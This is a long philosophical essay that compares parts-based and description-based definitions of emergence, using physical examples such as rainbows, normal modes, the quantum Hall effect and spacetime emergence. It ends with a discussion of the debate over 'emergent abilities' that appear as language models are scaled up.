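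A single pendulum pushed at regular intervals can be chaotic, so chaos doesn't require many parts. But predicting how a system moves on an attractor is a different problem from predicting whether it will reach the attractor. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 4, where an error of one part in a million can grow enough to make a forecast useless in about twenty steps. Yet its basin is easy to identify, because every starting point between 0 and 1 stays in that interval, where 4x(1 − x) never exceeds 1, and every starting point outside it goes to minus infinity. This attractor is the whole interval, so it isn't strange in the usual sense, but the example shows that chaos doesn't by itself make membership of a basin hard to deduce. Newman's claim is more plausible for systems whose basins interleave so finely that no measurement could separate them. Even then, the exact starting point determines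 the outcome, so the obstacle is a limit on measurement.

### The rainbow

A rainbow is a better test, because *ray optics* and *wave optics* both describe it well. Ray optics treats light as lines that bend and reflect, while wave optics treats it as waves, which can reinforce or cancel each other.

In a raindrop, a ray bends on entering, reflects once off the back and bends again on leaving. The angle at which it emerges, measured from the direction back towards the sun, depends on how far from the drop's centre line it entered:

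| Distance from centre line, as a fraction of the radius | Angle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1° |
| 0.6 | 33.2° |
| 0.8 | 41.2° |
| 0.86 | 42.0° |
| 0.9 | 41.5° |

For sunlight entering a raindrop farther and farther from its central axis, the angle between the returning ray and the axis rises to 42 degrees and then falls. Rays that enter between 0.5 and 0.6 of the drop's radius from the axis spread over five degrees, while rays that enter between 0.8 and 0.9 all leave within one degree. This crowding makes the bright bow. A surface or line where neighbouring rays crowd together like this is a *caustic*, and ray optics implies that the light there is infinitely bright.

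*Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes* (2025) explains that ray optics also couldn't account for the effect of drop size on a rainbow's colours, or for the faint extra arcs that sometimes appear inside the main bow. Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows* describes how Thomas Young explained the arcs in 1803 as interference between waves, and how George Airy worked out the full theory more than thirty years later. According to *Emergence in classical optics* (2024), Airy's theory gives a finite brightness and an arc spacing proportional to the wavelength to the power 2/3. Only the wavelength relative to the drop's size matters, so if the drops have an eighth of the radius, the arcs are about four times as far apart.

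Ray optics is supposed to be what wave optics becomes when the wavelength shrinks to zero. The physicist Fritz Rohrlich held that the mathematics changes smoothly in this limit and only its interpretation changes abruptly. Batterman, in *Theories Between Theories* (1995), replied that the mathematics doesn't change smoothly either. Suppose two equally strong rays meet after travelling distances that differ by a millimetre. At a wavelength of 500 nanometres, the difference is exactly 2,000 wavelengths, and the waves reinforce each other. At 499.875 nanometres it is 2,000.5 wavelengths, and they cancel. As the wavelength shrinks further, the spot where they meet keeps alternating between bright and dark, over ever smaller changes in wavelength, and never approaches the steady brightness that ray optics gives. Batterman adds that the formula for building waves out of rays fails at a caustic,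 where rays focus. Physicists therefore use a third theory, catastrophe optics, for the region between wave and ray optics.

A rainbow in the sky comes from many drops, but a single drop is enough for a caustic. *Optical Caustics in Natural Phenomena*, by Lock and Andrews, discusses the caustics people see when they look at a distant light through one droplet on a window pane. With only one droplet, the parts would have to be the rays. The physicist Michael Berry, quoted in *Emergence in classical optics*, treats a caustic as a collective phenomenon because no individual ray has one. But rays pass through each other without interacting, so they don't satisfy a definition that requires interacting components. The more detailed description also has no rays, only a continuous wave, so anyone who counts rays as the parts is taking them from the macro-description.

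Under a description-based definition, it is hard to say what about the rainbow fails to translate. Wave optics yields everything that anyone can see in a rainbow, and the infinite brightness that it doesn't yield isn't real. A better candidate is the explanation that caustics come in a few standard shapes that survive small distortions, which is why a slightly flattened drop still has a bow and why the same shapes occur with sound. Calculating the wave for one drop after another would reproduce this similarity without explaining it. A critic could reply that caustics are just mathematics we can extract from the wave equation, so the explanation is recoverable after all. Still, of the cases without interacting components, the rainbow has the strongest claim to meet the strict version of the definition.

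### Emergence without levels

Flat emergence does not involve higher and lower levels. One version, which Guay and Sartenaer (2016) call *transformational emergence* in *A New Look at Emergence*, relates an earlier state of a system to a later one. The later state emerges if it develops from the earlier one through a continuous process, without any nonphysical influence, and has entities, properties or powers that the laws governing the earlier state forbid.

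One example is the fractional quantum Hall effect. When a current flows through a conductor in a magnetic field, a voltage appears across the conductor, at right angles to the current. The ratio of this voltage to the current, called the Hall resistance, normally rises in proportion to the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that it can instead rise in steps, which physicists explained by assuming that electrons fill a series of energy levels in turn. Two years later, at lower temperatures and in stronger fields, other researchers found further steps, which correspond to fractions of a filled level such as 1/3 and 2/5. The earlier explanation ignored the forces between electrons, but physicists had to include them to explain the new steps. Robert Laughlin explained these steps using particle-like disturbances, now called *anyons*, that carry a fraction of an electron's charge.

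Guay and Sartenaer (2017), in *Emergent Quasiparticles*, argue that the best description of the conductor changes during the experiment. Both descriptions are versions of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and light, but the first has three dimensions of space and the second has two. The equations of the two-dimensional version contain a term that those of the three-dimensional version cannot, so the first cannot be gradually adjusted into the second. Guay and Sartenaer specify that their claim is about how best to describe the conductor, not how many dimensions it really has.

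They also deny that anyons are at a higher level than electrons. Physicists can model anyons as a collective behaviour of electrons, but they can also model electrons as bound groups of anyons, and a relation between levels shouldn't run both ways. Guay (2019), in *Composition and diachronic emergence*, calls the relation between the two a compositional mystery.

The conductor in the Hall case contains an enormous number of electrons, and the effect depends on their interactions. The case therefore shows emergence without levels, but it still involves parts. It is a very strong example of emergence on a parts-based definition. On a description-based definition, it counts only if we treat the conductor before and after the change as one system.

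In *Emergenza piatta* (2019), the Italian translation of his 2018 paper on flat emergence, Sartenaer gives a more general definition. A thing emerges from its cause if it has fundamental causal powers, meaning powers that the cause didn't already contain, even in latent form. Sartenaer and Baysan mention work that considers whether such an approach applies to spacetime.

One of Sartenaer's examples, unlike the Hall effect, starts with a single component. In *The Origin of the Universe Argument*, Humphreys describes a muon, which has no constituents according to current physics. After about two microseconds, it usually turns into an electron and two kinds of neutrino. Since the muon has no parts, it can't be separating into parts it already had. Humphreys counts this as emergence because the new particles come from the muon, exist independently of it and have different properties.

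A parts-based definition excludes the muon because it has no components. A description-based definition also excludes it, because "muon" describes what was there before the decay and "electron and two neutrinos" describes what was there after, so they are not two descriptions of the same thing. Flat emergence is therefore a third kind of definition, and the muon does not support the description-based one.

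It's also debatable whether the muon meets Sartenaer's own condition. Physicists can calculate what a muon will turn into and how often, which suggests that it had the power to produce electrons all along. This is Taylor's problem about sodium, applied to a case without parts. Sartenaer answers that the electron's properties couldn't have been latent in the muon, relying on Humphreys's view that a property doesn't exist until something has it. This answer won't convince anyone who accepts latent powers.

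### What the atoms explain

Supporters of parts-based definitions can answer most of these cases by arguing that equations with one variable are idealisations. On this view, the things the equations describe always have parts, such as atoms or animals, which the equations leave out.

This reply works for the animals. The crowding factor is in the equation because animals compete for food and space. Without it, the rule is x → r · x, and the population grows forever, stays the same or dies out, but never alternates. The mathematics explains why the alternation starts at r = 3, and it applies to the animals because they interact.

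The molecules in a raindrop affect the rainbow's position only by determining how strongly the water bends light, measured by its refractive index of about 1.33. Glass beads with an index of 1.5 make a bow at about 23 degrees, instead of 42 degrees for water. Any clear substance with the same index as water would put the bow in the same place, whatever its molecules were like.

Rueger discusses a similar example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a round peg an inch across doesn't fit through a square hole that measures an inch from corner to corner. The peg's atoms explain why it is rigid. Given that rigidity, geometry explains why it doesn't fit, because the sides of the hole are only 0.71 inches long. Rueger adds that mathematicians can sometimes derive this independence of small-scale detail. For instance, when they calculate a material's stiffness from its fine structure, the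 result may not depend, to a first approximation, on position within that structure.

Atoms explain even less about a bead that slides on a circular wire hoop, which a motor spins about its vertical diameter. At low speeds, the bead rests at the bottom. Above a certain speed it moves away from the bottom and settles partway up one side or the other, at an angle θ from the bottom given by

cos θ = g / (ω²R)

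where g is the strength of gravity, ω is the rate of spin and R is the hoop's radius. For a hoop with a radius of 10 centimetres, the change comes at about 1.6 turns per second, and at two turns per second the bead rests about 52 degrees up. As with the high and low phases, it now makes sense to ask which side the bead is on, though a sign in front of the angle is enough to express the answer.

The formula for the angle at which the bead settles doesn't include the bead's mass or anything about its atoms, so half a bead would settle at the same angle. We could rearrange the atoms, remove some, or take the bead apart and put it back together without changing the angle, so by Wimsatt's conditions the angle is no more emergent than mass is. Having parts therefore doesn't make the bead's behaviour emergent on a parts-based definition, because the parts don't produce that behaviour together.

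A better reply is that the components are the bead, the hoop, the motor and the Earth, which do interact. But this changes what the system is. It also makes the requirement for interacting parts very easy to meet, since almost anything interacts with its surroundings, as a weathervane does with the wind.

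## Whether variables, states or modes are parts after all

Only one quantity matters for the bead on its hoop, the angle, and neither the bead's atoms nor its surroundings supplied a convincing set of parts. Someone who thinks that emergence requires parts could look for them in the description itself. The argument would go like this:

1. Every description of a changing system has at least one variable, with at least two states.
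2. Variables and states are parts of the system, in a wider sense of "part".
3. These parts interact, and this is a fact about the system that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.
4. So whatever is emergent on a description-based definition has interacting parts after all.

The opening premise holds because a system with only one possible state can't change. The claims about parthood and interaction are harder to defend.

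*A Mereology for Emergence* (Calosi 2024) gives a formal version of the parts requirement, using *mereology*, the theory of parts and wholes. Calosi defines the *matter* of a composite thing as the sum of its parts other than itself, and calls a whole irreducible if it is distinct from its matter, as a statue may be distinct from its clay. He proposes that every emergent whole is irreducible. A thing with no parts other than itself is by definition its own matter, so it can't be irreducible and therefore can't be emergent. Calosi also assumes that anything with a part other than itself has at least two that don't overlap, so a single variable can't be a system's only such part. The logistic map has only one variable, x, so its parts would have to be states, or pieces of x.

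### States are alternatives

The three-state lamp, which flickers between two shades of red or stays green, is a good test of whether states are parts. The parts of a thing exist together, as a car's engine and wheels do, but the lamp can be in only one of its states at a time.

The number of states also causes trouble. If one component has m states and another has n, and every combination is possible, the whole has m × n states. Two coins have 2 × 2 = 4. A component that can vary needs at least two states, so splitting the lamp into two such components would require

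m × n = 3, with m and n both at least 2

which is impossible because 3 is prime. One component would have three states and the other would have one, and a component with one state never does anything.

A system with a prime number of states can still have several parts if some combination of the parts' states is forbidden. For example, if a lamp has two switches that cannot both be on, the switches have three joint states. But the table of probabilities doesn't show how the lamp was built, because the same table would fit a single disc with three positions. A non-prime number of states doesn't show that a system has components either, since a dial with four positions is still one dial.

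A continuous variable is easier to split. At r = 2.8 the logistic map settles at about 0.643, and we could treat the digits 6, 4 and 3 as parts that interact in the calculation of the next value. But in binary the same number starts 0.101001, so these "parts" come from the choice of number system and don't correspond to anything that could be removed from a population of animals.

The three states make up the lamp's state space, as a defender could point out, and the subsets of a state space obey the usual rules for parts. But the lamp isn't its state space. A menu similarly consists of dishes that are never all served at one dinner. The defender might also say that the lamp's history has parts, such as a red phase and then a green one, but these are episodes, not states. If the lamp starts green it stays green, so its history has no red episode, although its state space still includes both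 red states.

### Parts as large as the whole

McGivern (2005), in *Physicalism, Compositionality, and Parthood*, makes a much better case for a wider sense of "part", arguing that some explanations in physics divide a system into *non-spatial parts*. These count as parts because their combined behaviour yields the behaviour of the whole, even though they are not smaller than the whole or contained in one region of it.

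The van der Pol oscillator is one of his examples. When the damping η is small, its motion is approximately

x = a · cos t, where a′ = η · (a/2) · (1 − a²/4)

The fast component is the swing, cos t, and the slow component is the size of the swing, a. With η at 0.1, one swing takes about 6.3 units of time, and an oscillation of size 1 takes about five swings to grow to 1.9. Both components exist at once, unlike the lamp's states.

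But in this approximation, neither part changes the other. The equation for a doesn't contain the position within the swing, and the rhythm of the swing doesn't depend on a. Multiplying the two gives the motion of the whole. Similarly, we can write the light wave in a raindrop as a sum of simpler waves that each fill the drop, but these waves pass through one another. So McGivern's parts may meet a requirement for parts but not one for *interacting* parts.

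It is also unclear how many such parts there are. McGivern describes a planet's path in two ways known to ancient astronomers, as a small circle carried round a larger one and as a single circle whose centre is away from the Earth. Both can produce exactly the same path, but the first has two rotating components and the second has only one.

The philosopher L. A. Paul widens the word "part" further. According to Freij's *Spacetime Composition, Intuition and Familiarity* (2025), Paul holds that objects are composed of properties rather than smaller objects. If so, the lamp's present colour and warmth are both parts of it. This avoids the problem with alternatives, because only the present value of each variable counts as a part. However, we usually think that things interact by virtue of their properties, and a lamp's greenness doesn't act on its warmth.

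### Two masses and three springs

The argument also assumes that whether parts interact doesn't depend on how they are described. Springs are a simple counterexample. Franklin and Knox argue in *Emergence without limits* (2018) that the vibrations of a crystal are emergent. In *Ontological perspectives in crystal solids*, Fortin and Pasqualini go through the small model that Franklin and Knox build on.

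Take two masses of 1 unit, each tied to a wall by a spring of strength 1, and join them by a spring of strength 1.5. If x₁ and x₂ are their distances from their resting places, then

x₁″ = −x₁ − 1.5 · (x₁ − x₂)

x₂″ = −x₂ − 1.5 · (x₂ − x₁)

Each equation contains both positions, so the masses interact. Now let s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. Adding the equations gives one for s, and subtracting them gives one for d:

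s″ = −s

d″ = −4d

Neither equation contains the other variable, so the sum and the difference evolve independently. They are the system's *normal modes*, patterns of motion each with a single frequency. Their frequencies are 1 and 2 radians per unit of time.

Suppose we pull the first mass one unit out of place, hold the second at rest, and let go of both. After π units of time, the first mass is motionless at its resting place and the second is one unit out. In terms of masses, the first has passed its displacement to the second, but in terms of modes, nothing has passed between them, and the faster mode has four fifths of the energy throughout.

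Changing the variables doesn't alter the springs or discard any information. We can recover the positions exactly, since x₁ = (s + d)/2 and x₂ = (s − d)/2, so neither description is a coarse-graining of the other. We can also use the second description to predict observable effects. If the middle spring gave off light whenever it was compressed, the equation for d alone would give the frequency of the flashes.

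In a crystal, the masses are atoms. In the quantum version, each mode gains and loses energy in fixed steps, which physicists count as particles called *phonons*. Phonons carry heat and impurities scatter them, which explains why impurities make a crystal conduct heat less well. Fortin and Pasqualini object that atoms and phonons both belong to quantum mechanics, so it is hard to say that one theory emerges from another. They regard atoms and phonons as different ways of dividing the same system.

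The separation is exact only because each spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. If the wall springs also pulled with a force proportional to the cube of the displacement, the equation for s would contain d as well. In real crystals, phonons scatter off one another. Two independent oscillators with no friction or outside push can't move chaotically, so if a pair of masses does, no pair of separate modes could replace them. The springs therefore show only that some interactions depend on the description.

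### Recoding the coins

Changing the variables can also abolish synergy. In the earlier example, whether two coins now differ settles how the first coin lands next. That is one bit of information, and it is pure synergy if the variables are the two coins. But we can describe the same four states with different pairs of variables:

| Variables | Bits from the first variable | Bits from the second variable | Bits from both | Synergy |
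|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin, second coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First coin, whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second coin, whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These are the only ways to split four states into two variables with two values each, apart from renaming the values. In the first split, "whether they differ" is causally emergent in Rosas and colleagues' sense. In the other splits, it is one of the parts, and the system has no emergent features because a single variable carries everything predictable.

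A parts-based definition presupposes a way of dividing the system, so it makes emergence relative to a choice of parts. When the parts are variables, choosing them is much the same as choosing a description. This weakens the common complaint that description-based definitions make emergence relative to a choice of description.

### Whether some divisions are privileged

An obvious reply is that some divisions are better than others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's preferences. The two coins are in different places, so someone can inspect either without going near the other, but finding out whether they differ requires looking in both places. The masses are also in different places, connected by the middle spring, while each mode is spread over both masses.

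Interventions support the same conclusion. Turning over the second coin changes whether the coins differ, but not the first coin. Changing the first coin without changing whether they differ requires turning over both. Similarly, tapping one mass excites both modes, while exciting a single mode requires pushing both masses equally, in the same direction or in opposite ones.

This is a good reply, because location and possible interventions are facts about how a system is built. If a computer stored "first coin" in one memory cell and "whether they differ" in another, the recoded variables would be the local ones, and changing one cell would not change the other. Yet the table of states and probabilities would be the same. A supporter of parts can therefore say that the table omits real facts about the system, and that the parts-based definition depends on those facts rather than on an arbitrary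 choice.

But the two criteria sometimes pick out different parts. Atoms in a crystal have separate locations, so by location the parts are atoms. But it is much easier to set a great many atoms moving in step with a pulse of sound than to push one atom deep inside the crystal, so phonons are better candidates if parts are judged by what an experimenter can do with sound. Fortin and Pasqualini conclude that the mathematics doesn't favour any division and that the criterion has to come from outside it. Someone who favours the most basic components gets a world of atoms, someone who favours the total system gets a single crystal, and someone who adds no criterion has to accept atoms, phonons and crystal equally.

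The reply also undermines the argument it was meant to defend. The wider sense of "part" includes modes, states and recoded variables, but requiring parts to have a location would exclude most of them. If only local components count as parts, it is more definite whether parts interact, but the bead's angle and the light in a raindrop again have no interacting parts that produce the result.

Healey (2013), in *Physical composition*, argues that the way physics treats composition doesn't support a single hierarchy of parts, though he accepts that breaking matter down into atoms and smaller particles has been a great success. According to Pohlmann (2024), in *Mereological Models of Spacetime Emergence*, Healey's examples include light and the quanta of various fields, which don't straightforwardly divide into parts in space and time.

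### Spacetime from something that is not in space

We can't use location to privilege some parts over others if the parts have no location. Several theories of quantum gravity, which aim to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, suggest that spacetime emerges from something that isn't in space or time. In loop quantum gravity, for example, the basic structure is a network of nodes and links rather than a geometry. If emergence requires parts, either spacetime has non-spatial parts or it isn't emergent.

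Baron (2021), in *Parts of spacetime*, argued that things in spacetime cannot be composed of things that are not. The best-known argument for this starts from the observation that a whole and its parts share their location. A car's engine is wherever the car is, though the car's owner need not be. Baron, Calosi and Mariani (2025), in *Spacetime emergence and the fear of intimacy*, present the argument as three claims that can't all be true:

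- Every region of spacetime has a part that is not located in spacetime.
- Every region of spacetime is located somewhere in spacetime.
- If a whole has a location, each of its parts is located there too, at least partly.

Baron's other principles cause similar problems. One is that proper parts are smaller than the whole, and another is that the size of the whole depends on the sizes of its parts and the distances between them. Something outside space has neither a size nor a distance from anything else.

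Baron has also co-written two replies. In *Composing Spacetime*, Baron and Le Bihan reject the claim that parts must share the location of the whole. They rely on three basic rules, none of which mentions space: everything is a part of itself, a part of a part is a part of the whole, and no two different things are parts of each other. They accept that Baron's principles seem obvious for ordinary objects, but they think physics can overturn what seems obvious. Relativity, for example, would have been hard to develop if everyone had insisted that time was the same everywhere.

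They apply this to causal set theory, which starts with indivisible elements, some of which causally precede others. They add a relation of parthood, so that groups of elements form wholes. A diamond is hard although none of its molecules is, and perhaps a large enough whole with the right arrangement likewise has the causal structure of spacetime although its elements do not. They admit that they can't yet say which arrangement would do this or how, and that composition is less appealing here because much of its appeal came from its familiarity.

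Their defence shows that non-spatial composition is consistent. It is less clear that the relation they defend is composition, because other relations obey the same three rules. "Less than or equal to" obeys them, and nobody thinks that 3 is part of 5. The causal order in causal set theory also obeys them, but Baron and Le Bihan refuse to call it parthood because, they argue, the elements are indivisible. Baron and colleagues say in a footnote that formal properties alone would not amount to parthood in any meaningful sense.

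Baron and colleagues' own solution keeps the rule about shared location and denies that regions have locations. Sydney is located at a region, but the region is a location and isn't located anywhere. It belongs to spacetime by being part of it. This removes the contradiction, but only because a region then has no location for its parts to inherit. It also makes the claim that regions have unlocated parts trivial, since each region is an unlocated part of itself. Baron and colleagues therefore reword the claim to say that every region has a part that is not a region.

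Freij would apply the rule only to wholes and parts located in the same structure. Physicists already speak of locations in configuration space, where one point represents the arrangement of an entire system. But location in that sense can't be used as it was for the coins. In the configuration space of the two masses, x₁ and x₂ are one pair of axes, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives the modes.

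*Locating Spacetime's Parts* (Gan, 2026) offers a more constructive defence. It uses mereotopology, which adds a relation of *connection* to the theory of parts, and proposes rules for connection that resemble those for location. Gan derives a theory of location from a further principle linking the two. Being located somewhere would then emerge from being connected to something. Gan notes in an earlier abstract, in the programme of CFCUL's *Spacetime* workshop in Lisbon (2023), that connected things need not be in space. Connection might also supply a reason to prefer one division to another, which the coins lacked without location, but only if a physical theory settled which things are connected before anyone chose the variables.

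Pohlmann gives a more general reason to persist with composition. Composition helps to explain emergence in biology, economics and elsewhere, so we might expect it to help with spacetime too. Pohlmann calls this argument modest and doubts that the evidence from physics is strong. Composition also faces a counting problem. If spacetime is continuous, it has uncountably many points, but there may be only countably many basic elements, too few to give each point its own. One answer is that what emerges is not continuous but looks so at large scales. Another is to let points share elements.

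Even if composition succeeds, a definition that requires *interacting* parts has a further difficulty, because interaction normally takes time and here time is among the things that have to emerge. Baron and Le Bihan make the related point that the basic relations of causal set theory may not be causal in the usual sense. So the definition would need a wider meaning of "interact" as well as of "part".

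### What the wider word costs

In Calosi's system, the parts requirement rules out emergence in anything without parts. If having two states or two properties is enough to give a thing parts, almost everything has parts, and the requirement rules out almost nothing. A weathervane would meet the requirement, with its possible bearings as parts, so some other condition would have to explain why its pointing roughly north isn't emergent.

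The requirement would also be much less useful in practice, because Wimsatt's tests need parts that someone can swap or remove. Modes partly qualify, since an experimenter can suppress the faster one by pulling both masses the same distance in the same direction. States don't qualify at all, because nobody can remove one shade of red from the lamp and see how the green behaves without it.

The word "part" can be used to cover variables, states or modes without contradicting any fact about springs or coins, but "emergence requires parts" would then mean little more than that an emergent phenomenon needs a system with more than one possible state. Every description-based definition already allows for that.

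## What "emergent ability" means in research on language models

A language model has parts by any of these standards. It is a network of simple units called neurons, which pass signals to one another, and most of its parameters are the strengths of the connections between them. But research on language models usually defines an emergent ability by comparing models of different sizes, not by how the neurons interact or by comparing two descriptions of one model.

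### Abilities that appear with scale

The definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In their sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays near the level of random guessing and then, past some threshold, rises well above it. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of computation in training or the amount of training text. Some of their examples are:

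| Ability | Model family | Size at which scores rose above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The word-meaning test shows how a forecast can go wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause. A large enough version of PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had suggested.

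The best-known example is still three-digit addition, on which GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 percent. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace these figures to a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. The figures are now old, since GPT-3 dates from 2020.

Wei and colleagues' definition compares a network with other networks, not with its own components, so it isn't parts-based, even though parameters are components and Wei and colleagues cite Anderson's *More Is Different*. Researchers can also increase scale without adding components, by training the same network for longer. And having more components doesn't guarantee more ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat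 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a broad set of exam questions, thanks to more training text and better filtering. Wei and colleagues had allowed that better data might lower the threshold for an ability.

The definition also isn't description-based, since a score is only one description of each model. It most resembles Rueger's, which also compares systems that differ in a setting. But Rueger doesn't require the change to be unpredictable, while the language-model definition depends partly on what forecasters could have predicted from the smaller models.

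Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that if people had only ever built models large enough to have all these abilities, we couldn't call any ability emergent in this sense. The large networks would be exactly the same, but there would be no smaller models to compare them with. The condition about extending a trend requires an actual trend, so it isn't enough that smaller models would have failed if anyone had built them.

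### Ten tokens in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others, then

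P(all ten right) = p¹⁰

When p is 0.5, this is about 0.1 percent. When p is 0.9, it is about 35 percent.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 34.9% |

The *loss* here is −ln p, the kind of quantity that training reduces. It falls steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. A small test makes the contrast greater, because a model with a 0.1 percent chance of getting each question right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

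Schaeffer and colleagues' general version, for a model with N parameters and an answer of L tokens, is

loss = (N/c)^α

accuracy ≈ exp(−loss)^L

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Both lines are smooth functions of N, but the second becomes steeper as the answers get longer.

This reasoning fits the addition figures fairly well. If every answer had three digits and the model had an equal and independent chance of getting each one right, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would mean chances of about 22, 43 and 93 percent per digit. The chance per digit would then rise by about 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between the two smaller models and about 44 between the two larger ones, so the leap between the larger models disappears. This check is rough because some sums have four digits and one token can cover several digits.

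Schaeffer and colleagues admit that a model's chances of getting different tokens right are not independent. This matters because if a model always got all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a perfect answer from 50 to 90 percent, and the scoring would not create a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also took four GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and scored them in two ways. As the models got larger, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Wei had labelled emergent abilities by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, which gave credit only for matching the correct answer exactly or for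 giving the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only for getting several images right in a row.

The scoring rule can create a false threshold. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so can pooling easy and hard questions, even when scores on each kind of question rise more smoothly.

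Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores stayed at chance. They thought this didn't explain why or when the scores would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement, not that language models can't have such abilities.

### Two descriptions of the same answers

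The loss and the score on a set of answers are two descriptions of the same thing, and the p¹⁰ formula converts one into the other. Where the formula holds, a jump in the score, however steep, is not emergent on a description-based definition.

But "loss" has two meanings in this debate. The table above shows the loss on the answer's tokens, while the loss that developers track during training is an average over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0, the average falls by only 0.00002. So a model could learn to add with almost no visible change in its training loss. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) mentions that the average can also hide new capabilities because a network may acquire several at once and so appear to improve smoothly.

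Training loss therefore doesn't determine the score on a particular task. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same average loss on text but very different abilities. The loss can't be translated into the score, but this isn't emergence, because the average loss is only another summary of what the model does. A micro-description, from which the score could follow, would cover the weights (the connection strengths) and the activity of the neurons.

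Public accounts of the mirage result mixed up several definitions. Quanta Magazine reported that the ability to add "isn't emergent", meaning it doesn't appear in a sudden, unpredictable jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's HAI institute that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments don't test that claim, because a network's skill at addition can improve smoothly with size even if none of its neurons can add.

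### Evidence on jumps since the mirage paper

Some objections to Schaeffer and colleagues are about their measures. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a fair reason to doubt that counting wrong tokens measures skill at arithmetic, but it doesn't refute the claim that the jump depends on the measure. They have a better case against the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to spot jumps in BIG-Bench scores. It required the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result would be only

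(90 − 5) / 10 = 8.5

although most people would call that a jump.

Berti and colleagues also mention tasks on which scores jumped even under measures that give partial credit. One is French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU itself can produce abrupt jumps. It usually counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero.

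Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks at intervals during training. Plotted against training loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on nearly the same curve. On eight tasks, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

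For the exam questions, the threshold also appeared in two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but the model was not necessarily learning the answers. With four options, a model that gives one option a probability of 100 percent at random has an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75, though it is guessing just as much.

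Past the threshold, however, the scores climb gradually, so the graph bends rather than jumps. The new definition still compares one model with another, or a model with an earlier stage of its own training.

Chance can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful networks generally rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one network of each size might therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise in performance, depending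 on the seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of language models, after resetting part of each network and training it further with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the new training data, the model with half a billion parameters failed to answer in the right format in some runs and scored at chance or better in others. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better in every run. The smaller model's loss on the exam questions also fell into clusters, but its general training loss did not.

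These results partly support both sides. Individual networks differ sharply in what they can do, even under a better measure. But the size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance, and the underlying probability of success changes more smoothly. There was also a minimum size. In one series, no network with fewer than three layers could do the longer sums, but some with three layers did them well. Most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical network jumps is a poor guide to the minimum. It's unclear how far these findings apply to large models, because training hundreds of them from scratch would cost too much.

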